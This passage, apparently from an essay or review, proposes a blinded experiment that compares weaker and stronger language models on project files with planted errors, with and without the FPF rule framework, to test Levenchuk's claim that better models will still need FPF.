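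FPF tells users to prefer general methods that improve with scale over special-purpose rules, unless a trial at two or more scales shows that the special rules win. That advice suggests a way to test FPF itself, since FPF is a very large collection of special-purpose rules and the general alternative is a stronger model. Experimenters could give a weaker and a stronger model the same project files, with mistakes like the one about "reliable" planted in them. Half the runs would have FPF attached, and the other half would have a short instruction to define terms and cite evidence. Reviewers who didn't know which runs used FPF would count the mistakes that reached the final decision. If FPF helped the weaker model but made no difference to the stronger one, that would count against Levenchuk's claim that better models will still need it.
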